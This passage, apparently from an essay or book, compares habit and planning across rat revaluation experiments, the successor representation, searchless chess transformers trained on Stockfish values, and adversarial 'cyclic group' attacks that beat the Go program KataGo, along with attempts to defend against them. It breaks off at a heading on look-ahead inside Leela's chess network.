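where $I$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each further step counts.

The same matrix follows from the ordinary definition of value, as *Reward Bases* sets out. Let $r$ list the reward in each state, and let $T$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state (its row) to each other state (its column) under the agent's current policy. The value of each state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, two steps later and so on:

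$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2T^2r + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2T^2 + \dots)\,r = Mr.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the series in brackets by $I-\gamma T$ cancels every term except $I$, so

$$M = (I-\gamma T)^{-1}.$$

The agent can thus store $M$ and $r$ separately and multiply them when it needs a value.

Suppose a rat can turn left at the start, into chamber A and on to box X with 10 units of food, or right, into chamber B and on to box Y with 2 units. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. For the left-hand route, with the states in the order "turning left at the start", A, X, the matrices are

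$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.81\\0&1&0.9\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of $M$ predicts one visit to A, discounted to 0.9, and one to X, discounted to 0.81. Turning left is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the same calculation gives 1.62 for turning right.

The experimenter now either swaps the food between the boxes or reroutes the paths so that A leads to Y and B leads to X. In both cases the rat should now turn right. The experimenter puts the rat into A and B several times and lets it run on from there, but never puts it back at the start, because a few runs from the start would be enough to retrain any habit.

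| Method | After training: left / right | Food swapped: left / right | Paths swapped: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 8.1 / 1.62 | 8.1 / 1.62 | 8.1 / 1.62 |
| Successor representation | 8.1 / 1.62 | 1.62 / 8.1 | 8.1 / 1.62 |
| Search | 8.1 / 1.62 | 1.62 / 8.1 | 1.62 / 8.1 |

A rat with model-free cached values stores one number for each turn and updates it only after making that turn. Running from A and B doesn't change its numbers for the turns at the start, so it goes left after either change. A rat with the successor representation learns the new amounts of food as part of $r$, and multiplying them by the old top row gives the right answer. When the paths swap, however, it updates only the rows of $M$ for the states it has just left, A and B, so the row for turning left still predicts X. A search works forwards from the start one step at a time, so it uses the new information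 about A when it reaches A.

The successor representation also fails when a change should alter the rat's later choices. Suppose X holds 2 units and Y holds 10, so the rat turns right, and A has a second exit to an empty box. If the experimenter puts 20 units in the empty box, the rat should turn left. But the rat learned its predictions for turning left while it never used that exit, so they include no visits to the box, and it keeps turning right.

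Tolman and Honzik's block changed a path, so a rat with a successor representation should still have expected Path 2 to lead to the food. However, if meeting the block made the shared stretch itself unpleasant, the value of that stretch would have changed, and a stored prediction that Path 2 leads there would be enough to make the rat avoid Path 2. Bouchekioua and colleagues give much the same explanation when they apply sensory preconditioning to the maze.

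### People find swapped paths harder

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) gave people tests of this kind. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see the sequences from the second stimulus onward, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they choose between the two first stimuli, which they have not seen since the swap.

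Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to swapped rewards than to swapped paths. People also had difficulty when the change required a different choice later in the sequence, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*. The successor representation predicts this pattern, which Momennejad and colleagues described as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". But people did not fail completely when the paths changed, so they probably combine stored predictions with some planning.

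A pure planner could show the same pattern if it learned about paths more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which reports revaluation tests on 130 low-risk drinkers, also simulated such a planner. The planner moves its estimates of rewards nine-tenths of the way to each new observation, but its estimates of transitions only three-tenths. In the rat's maze, one look at each swapped box would change its estimates from 10 and 2 units to 2.8 and 9.2, and it would turn right at once. One look at each swapped path would leave it 70 per cent sure of the old layout, so it would expect 7.6 units on the left and 4.4 on the right, and wrongly turn left. After a second look it would expect 5.92 and 6.08, and turn right. An experimenter who allowed only one look would therefore wrongly conclude that the planner relied on stored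 predictions.

The opposite error is also possible. A rat with cached values might rehearse remembered runs while it rests between the change and the test, and use them to update its values for the starting point. It would then pass both tests without searching when it chooses. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to test the rat immediately after the change or observe its brain activity during the rest.

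### A habit that imitates planning

Much of the later work on habit and planning uses the two-step task, which produces hundreds of informative choices from one participant instead of a single test. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the standard version. The participant picks one of two stimuli, here called top and bottom. Top leads to a left-hand state 70 per cent of the time and to a right-hand state otherwise, and bottom does the reverse. In either state, the participant chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the participant has to keep learning.

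The trials that best separate model-free learning from planning are those in which a participant chooses top, lands in the right-hand state even though top usually leads elsewhere, and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose top again because that choice was followed by money, while a planner becomes more likely to choose bottom because it leads to the right-hand state more often.

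Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning in this task. One such strategy tracks where rewards have recently appeared and follows a fixed habit for each location: if on the left, choose top; if on the right, choose bottom. After the trial meant to distinguish habit from planning, this rule selects bottom, as planning does, although it contains no information about where either stimulus leads. Akam and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to the task can introduce correlations between trials, which cause the standard analysis to misclassify even a simple model-free learner as a planner.

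According to *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the rule works best when the good and bad options differ sharply and the participant has had plenty of practice, as in most animal versions of the task. The paper also cites evidence that practice has this effect in people. Doing a second mental task at the same time normally disrupts planning, but after extensive training people still make choices that look planned, probably because they have turned the plan into a routine.

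That paper dealt with the problem by reversing the transitions from time to time, so that top began to lead mostly to the right. The two-entry rule then gives the wrong answer until the animal relearns it. The paper also warns against treating slower responses after an unlikely transition as a sign of planning. If each state always calls for the same movement, the animal may have prepared the wrong movement.

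But reversals can also become part of training. An animal that has been through enough of them could learn four entries, one for each combination of reward location and transition direction. Recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one trial to the next, can also learn from reward alone to make planning-like choices on such tasks. Even the rat's maze, which separated cached values, stored predictions and search, would not separate them in an animal with long experience of swaps, because that animal would need only the rule "turn left if neither or both of the swaps have happened, and otherwise right".

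A test therefore needs changes that training did not cover, and enough of them to make a lookup table impractical. Even then, an animal or program might pass by using a short rule that covers them all, as Blockhead did for every arrangement of its blocks. Epstein and colleagues at least knew exactly what each pigeon had practised.

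## A chess transformer that plays without search

Chess has far too many positions for a lookup table, and nearly every game soon reaches one that the player has never seen. The strongest chess programs rely heavily on search. Stockfish, usually considered the strongest, examines huge numbers of continuations before it moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to compile the results of Stockfish's search into a network that would play without searching.

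The ChessBench dataset contains about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. Stockfish ran for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the player's chance of winning after making it. This produced 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to compute one at a time.

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict these values from a written description of the position and a move. They divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins, and the network outputs a probability for each. The largest network has 270 million weights in 16 layers. It takes 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds if it spends 50 milliseconds on each legal move.

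The dataset contains each position only once, however often it came up. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network on these deduplicated positions, and it solved 83.3 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. When they instead trained the same network on positions in proportion to how often they occurred, so that common openings dominated, it solved 49.9 per cent. Variety in training helped this network much as random walks helped the network trained on Manhattan's streets.

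### Comparing moves or predicting them

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three different targets, each of which gives a different way of choosing a move:

- An action-value network predicts the chance of winning after a given move. The player runs it once for every legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest value.
- A state-value network predicts the chance of winning for the side about to move. The player uses the rules to work out the position after each legal move, and chooses the one that is worst for the opponent.
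- A behavioural cloning network predicts which move Stockfish rated highest. One forward pass gives a probability for every move, and the player makes the most probable one.

Players that use action values or state values still do a little online search, because they compare actions by their predicted results. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes both as "depth-one search". Everything beyond the first step is compiled. The courier would do the same if the table gave the distance remaining along each street instead of a direction, leaving the courier to compare distances at every junction.

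The cloned player also picks the move with the highest number, but each number is its estimate of the probability that Stockfish would choose that move. These estimates needn't contain any information about where the moves lead.

Cloning produced much weaker players. Elo ratings measure chess strength from game results and can be compared only within one pool of players. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent. With small networks trained on the same games, the action-value player rated 492 points above the cloned one. But its network had about 30 times as many training examples, because each position has many legal moves. When every network got 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value players led the cloned player by 252 and 264 points respectively.

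The cloned network lacks the one-step comparison, but it also learns from poorer data, because its labels give only Stockfish's top move, not how good the others were. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the poorer data explains most of the 250-point gap, and that training on Stockfish's preferences among all the moves would largely close it.

A later network gives some support to that idea. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a 191-million-weight transformer on games that the open-source program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela uses tree search, and the network learned to predict how much of the search went to each move, which is more informative than the chosen move alone. The Chessformer was rated 2374 when it played its most probable move after a single forward pass. The largest network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299 on the same scale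 and used about 56 times as much computation per move. The Chessformer's design is also better suited to the geometry of the board, so the improvement can't all be credited to the training target.

The same Chessformer plays very well without search, but its rating rose by about 90 points, to 2466, when it compared the values of the positions after each legal move. This one-step search took roughly 20 times the computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) had reported a smaller gain, from 2347 to 2385, for an earlier version.

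### How strong the searchless player is

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament in which each pair of players met 400 times. The players included AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, and an older Leela network. Both programs have a policy output and a value output, so they can play with no search, with a one-step comparison, or with a full tree search, here limited to 400 simulations per move. Each player also tried 10,000 puzzles and had to find every move of the solution.

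| Player | Search when choosing a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | One step | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | One step | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | One step | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy output | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output | One step | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
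| Leela, policy output | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output | One step | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Full | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Full | 2935 | 100.0% |

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appear in the training data, so memorisation does not explain the puzzle results. The overlap is 14.7 per cent for positions from ordinary games, but most of the shared positions come from the first few moves.

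Search still makes a large difference, adding 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. The largest transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, which gives it an expected score of only about 9 per cent in games between them. The gain from search can be even greater when the network is weak and the search is long. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

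The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, yet it was 171 Elo points weaker in games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found a more extreme case in *Beyond Search-Imitation* when they trained the Chessformer further on puzzles alone. Its score on a larger puzzle set rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but it lost about 260 Elo points. A player solving a puzzle can assume there is a tactic to find, whereas most positions in a game don't contain one.

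On Lichess, the 270-million-weight player reached a rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games (a few minutes each) against people. Against bots, its rating was only 2299 after 228 games. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. People tend to resign lost games, while bots play on. Bots may also be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Strong players who studied its games found that most of its losses to bots resulted from a single blunder in the game.

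Ruoss and colleagues call 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues avoid that description, because online ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, has since played the released networks against a version of Stockfish limited to 2000, and they rated 2403, 2584 and 2505 in order of size. They are clearly strong by this measure too, although the middle network rated higher than the largest.

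Nobody has found an easy way to make a searchless player much stronger. Miłosz and colleagues had the Chessformer play itself without search and trained it on the results, so that it would do more than imitate a program that searches. Their best version gained about 17 points, but they note that some of the gain was probably luck, because they picked that version from many.

### Signs of limited depth

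If a network searched within a forward pass, extra layers should let it look further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues tested small networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of weights. Those with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7, 40.5, 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of the puzzles, respectively. Depth evidently matters up to a point, but the improvement doesn't show that the networks were searching, since many other calculations need several layers. The scores levelled off after 8 or 16 layers, but the deeper networks also had to be narrower, so further steps might still have been useful.

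Forced checkmates give a more direct measure of how far ahead a player can see. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer on positions where the player can force mate in a given number of moves. It solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 98.8 per cent in two, 92.6 per cent in three, 77.2 per cent in four and 58.0 per cent in five.

The greater number of chances to go wrong only partly explains why the network solves fewer of the longer mates. To solve a mate in five, it has to find a good first move and then solve a mate in four. If those later positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, it found the first move about 58.0 / 77.2 = 75 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 83 per cent for the first move of a mate in four and 94 per cent for a mate in three. An exhaustive search would find all of these mates, but would take longer on the deeper ones.

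In one game, the 270-million-weight transformer captured a knight with its rook and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated it as worse. One move later, the network also rated its position as worse. A slightly deeper search, using the same network to score positions, could have exposed the mistake before the capture.

These failures don't rule out some look-ahead inside such networks, and researchers have found evidence of it in one of Leela's networks. Training can also encourage look-ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* reports that a network trained to predict future moves as well as the next one was rated 653 points above a cloned policy.

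### Won games that it did not finish

The transformer had trouble finishing games it was winning easily. It sometimes switched repeatedly between winning plans, which prolonged the game. Ruoss and colleagues give an example in which the 9-million-weight player could force checkmate in three moves with a knight check, but chose a different check that led to mate in five. Either check would have won if the player had followed through, but it could switch plans again on the next move, and a longer game gave it more chances to blunder. It sometimes drew or lost from positions that were almost certain wins.

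The fault began with the training data. Stockfish normally reports how many moves away a forced mate is, but Ruoss and colleagues converted every forced mate to a winning chance of 100 per cent. Very good positions without a forced mate fell into the same top bin, which by their formula starts at an advantage of about 13 pawns, or roughly a queen and a rook by the usual count. When several moves lead to that bin, the player can't use their values to pick one that makes progress. A courier near the depot would have the same trouble using a table of distances to it that rounded all short distances down to zero.

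The player also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next. It could manage without memory if the labels had multiplied the value of a win by 0.99 for every move it took. A mate in three would then be worth 0.970 and a mate in five 0.951. These values fall into different bins, so a network that predicted them accurately could choose the quicker mate afresh on every move. Search alone would not be enough either, because a search that found both mates and scored each at 100 per cent would not favour either one unless it counted the moves.

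Ruoss and colleagues changed how the player chose moves in won positions, without retraining the network. When the network gave each of its five best moves a chance of winning above 99 per cent, and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the player made Stockfish's choice among them. The Lichess ratings are therefore for a player that used a search engine to finish won games and otherwise played without search.

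The failure helps to show what end the player represents. It chooses moves using a number that stands for its chance of winning, so it does represent an end in a modest sense. But that number measures how promising a position is, and doesn't distinguish being about to win from having won. For most of the game this is harmless, because a player that keeps improving its chances usually ends up giving mate. It becomes a problem only when the chances can't improve any further.

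The network only predicts values, and a separate line of code picks the move with the highest value. If a programmer changed that line to pick the lowest, the same network would guide a player that tried to lose, and it would begin giving away its pieces at once. This is like moving the courier's marker for the depot. The cloned network can't be reversed this way, because its least probable moves are those that Stockfish is least likely to choose, which are not necessarily the ones that lose fastest. Changing its goal would probably require retraining, whether or not imitating a winner had given it the aim of winning.

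### Unfamiliar positions and a different aim

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how far a cloned player's skill extends. They trained a 270-million-weight network on about 525 million ChessBench positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position in which a side had more pieces of some kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions, less than half a per cent of the data, can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The network could choose any move, including illegal ones.

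| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
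| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network applied the rules of movement very well in unfamiliar positions. The last row comes from artificial boards on which White has 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks, and even there nine moves in ten were legal. On the unfamiliar puzzles, the only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their own king from attack. The network made this error in 4 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece. General-purpose language models do much worse on this kind of test. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that their moves became close to random, and illegal moves much more common, in positions unlike those they had probably trained on.

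The quality of the moves is harder to judge. The network fully solved 54.7 per cent of unfamiliar puzzles, against 58.8 per cent of familiar ones, which suggests that it had learned tactical patterns that did not depend on the usual set of pieces. Its agreement with Stockfish fell much further in ordinary positions with extra pieces, but agreement is harder to interpret there because a player with three queens often has many good moves, whereas a puzzle has one clearly best move. On the boards full of knights and rooks, White has dozens of legal moves, so a random move might be among Stockfish's top ten about as often as the network's move was.

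In Chess960, the pieces on each side's back row start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings much less useful. The network still tended to play its usual first moves, advancing the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 new starting positions. Stockfish made one of those two moves in only 267 and varied its choice much more with the arrangement.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 out of 20. It scored 61 per cent in standard chess, finishing third of the six players, and 36 per cent in Chess960, finishing fifth. Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so poor opening moves can't explain the drop. The unusual starting arrangement evidently still affected later positions.

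Ruoss and colleagues' players, which compare move values, have the same weakness. The 9-million-weight version was rated 2054 on Lichess in standard chess against bots, and 1539 in Chess960.

The cloned network's Lichess ratings, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, seem to contradict this. But the two games have separate pools of players, and people made up 14 per cent of its opponents in standard chess and 57 per cent in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also play worse in Chess960, because they too rely on openings and patterns they have learned, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position. The network's rating against people could therefore stay level even if it played worse.

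The hardest test was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. The network scored 15 per cent and finished last of six, behind five levels of a Stockfish variant that supports Horde's rules. On Lichess it reached a rating of 1178, better than only 8.4 per cent of Horde players. About 97 per cent of its moves as Black were legal. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about two games in three would include an attempted illegal move within Black's first 40 moves.

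In the results table published by Mészáros and colleagues, the network lost 205 of its 250 tournament games as Black and drew none, which leaves 45 wins. Their text gives 76 wins as Black, but 76 is the total for both colours when its 31 wins as White are included, and it matches the overall score of 15 per cent. The weakest of the engines won 93 of its 250 games as Black.

The 45 wins do not show that the network adapted to a new goal. Mészáros and colleagues say that, as Black, it learned that capturing pieces is advantageous, but it could not have learned this from Horde, because its weights did not change and its input contained only the current position. Capturing undefended pieces is usually good in standard chess, where it helps a player give mate later. In Horde, the same habit leads directly to the new way of winning. A program that searched using the rules of standard chess would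 also not pursue the new goal until somebody changed its test for a win.

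## Go networks and the trap that search does not repair

A deeper search would have caught many of the chess transformer's blunders. But strong game programs use a network to guide the search and score the positions it reaches, so the network's mistakes can carry over into the search. The best-studied case comes from Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the whole group. The game ends when both players pass one after the other.

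### A network that learns from its own search

The training loop behind most strong Go programs comes from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and later extended to chess as AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it works. The program starts with random weights and plays against itself. For each position, its network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of a tree search. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

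$$Q(s,a)+U(s,a),\qquad U(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $P$ is the network's probability for the move in position $s$, $N$ is the number of simulations that have already taken that move, and $Q$ is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions those simulations reached. The term $U$ directs simulations towards moves to which the network gives a high probability but which few simulations have taken. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

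Moves that lead to good positions attract more visits, so the visit counts usually favour stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. The program chooses its move according to these counts, and after the game it trains the network to reproduce them. If $p$ is the network's list of move probabilities, $\pi$ the list that the search produced from its visit counts, and $z$ the actual winner, training reduces

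$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations take it. Training then pushes the probability towards 75 per cent. The next search starts from this better guess and can spend its simulations on finer questions. Each round compiles some of the search into the network.

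After 40 days and 29 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, so search added over 2,000 points. The rating from compiled skill alone was still nearly as high as the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search.

KataGo, a free program that learns in much the same way, shows a similar gap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo's strongest network in 2022 would rate about 2,738 without search on a list of professional players, the level of a weak professional. With 512 simulations per move, it would rate about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. These estimates depend on a long chain of comparisons between programs, but KataGo with search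 is clearly much stronger than any person in ordinary play.

### Tricking KataGo into passing

Wang and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo. These attackers learned through a loop like AlphaGo Zero's, except that they played against a frozen copy of KataGo. When an attacker's search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attackers could query that network freely but had no access to its weights.

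The first attacker secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through KataGo's area. Human players would agree that these stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules for these matches, which were also common in KataGo's training, leave the stones on the board and give KataGo no points for the territory around them. KataGo could capture them but passes instead. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game, and wins on the count. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. After KataGo's last move, its network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent.

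A little search repairs this mistake. The attacker's win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo used 8 visits (simulations) per move, and the attack no longer worked by 32 visits. This is probably because the search needs to look only two passes ahead to reach the end of the game, which the program scores by the rules instead of using the network's estimate.

Wang and colleagues also added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a second one against KataGo with this rule in place.

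### A ring of stones

The second attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Removing the rule about passing made no real difference. The attacker won 82 per cent of 50 games against a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 games against 10 million, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

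This attacker ranked at about the level of a novice after playing more than 2,300 games against people on a public server. It still beats KataGo by exploiting a cyclic group, a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself.

The attacker first builds a small group that seems doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker builds a second wall outside the ring, so that the ring has enemy stones on both sides. It then fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring. For most of this time KataGo could save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it. Instead it plays elsewhere, with its estimated chance of winning above 99 per cent. That estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

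Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself causes the misjudgement. They took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the best next moves or any group's liberties or prospects. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that such networks learn to judge whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone and adding up the liberties they find. This works on a group with ends, but on a ring the information can return to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties more than once. Large rings in danger are very rare in normal games, so a network with this fault would still judge nearly all positions correctly.

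### Why more search helps so little

If the network rates the ring as safe, it predicts a win after almost any move. A move that saves the ring then looks no better than one that gains a point elsewhere, so the search is unlikely to examine it. The opponent's attacking moves look pointless too. The search can find the danger only if it follows one of these lines until the ring is captured or nearly captured, because the position is then an ordinary one that the network can judge.

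Suppose the capture is eight moves away, four of them the attacker's, and the network gives each of those four a probability of 5 per cent. While every option looks equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities, so only about one simulation in 160,000 would follow the attacker's moves to the end. Once a simulation does, the search concentrates on that line and the estimate drops sharply, but by then it may be too late to save the ring.

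Extra search corrects some of these errors. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With its original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 50,000 visits it found a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

But the attacker also learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of the earlier version's wins, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When the fully trained attacker beat KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

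Training corrects the network's estimates using the actual winner of each game, but only for positions that come up. KataGo learned by playing itself, and if neither side's network rates a ring as vulnerable, neither side will try to capture one. The search can't provide the missing correction, because its visit counts come from the same faulty estimates.

### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with cyclic groups. Within months, KataGo almost always beat the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would hold against attackers trained to beat them.

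The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third used a new player built around a vision transformer. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. If the convolutional design caused the fault, the new player should have avoided it.

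| Player | New attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training computation, relative to the player's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 42% | 26% |
| Vision-transformer player | 78% | 467% |

All four attackers in the table used cyclic groups. The attacks differed in details that would hardly matter to a human defender, such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. The networks had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what rings have in common.

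Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games against 512 visits but was much less successful against more search. One of the attackers trained against the nine-round version similarly won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defences therefore helped by making attacks harder to develop and leaving search able to deal with some of them. However, the network produced by the nine rounds lost about two-thirds of its games to the KataGo network it started from.

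The vision-transformer player is weaker than KataGo, playing at about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. It also had far less training than its attacker, so its loss of 78 per cent of games is not a fair measure of how well the design resists attack. But even the original attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, more than a novice could expect from ordinary play. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play.

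A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared such a network with a convolutional one, both trained on human games. In 720 games started from positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat the convolutional network 70 per cent of the time and the mixed one 24 per cent of the time. However, the researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the earlier defences failed when new attackers were trained against them.

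### What people can do about it

People can carry out the attack as well as defend against it. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. By contrast, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), he had a two-stone advantage, according to technews (2026) in *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*.

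The weakness was still well known among professionals in August 2026. Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a broadcast that people could beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He said the method came from weak programs trained against strong ones, which fits the cyclic attack, but this is a player's account, not a measured win rate.

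Defending is easier still. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment would escape these traps virtually every time. Where the trap is a ring, the defender only has to capture the stones inside it before the opponent closes in. A beginner can learn this from one sentence of advice, but KataGo trained on examples for more than a year and still lost to new versions of the trap.

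The comparison slightly favours people. The attacker practised against a frozen opponent for about a million games. Nobody can do that to a human player, who might have strange weaknesses too. A person also learns between games, while KataGo's weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it. But these differences don't excuse KataGo's failure to save the ring, because saving it requires only the rules of capture, which KataGo already has.

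KataGo's search scores finished games by the rules, so it has an exact test for winning, which the chess transformer lacked. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it has no represented end. It loses because it misjudges positions earlier in the game. With search, it found a way around the passing trick within 32 visits but found none around some of the rings within a billion, although its test for winning was the same.

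## Look-ahead inside the Leela chess network

A network that plays without external search could still be looking ahead within a forward pass. Game results and puzzle scores can't show whether it does, because a network that had learned enough tactical patterns would play many of the same moves. Researchers have therefore switched off Leela Chess Zero's tree search and examined its network directly.

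Leela's network is convenient to study because it represents each of the 64 squares separately. It is a transformer with 15 layers, and every layer updates a list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. Each head gives a weight to every ordered pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in all. The network scores each move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

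### Tracing a move that nobody has played yet

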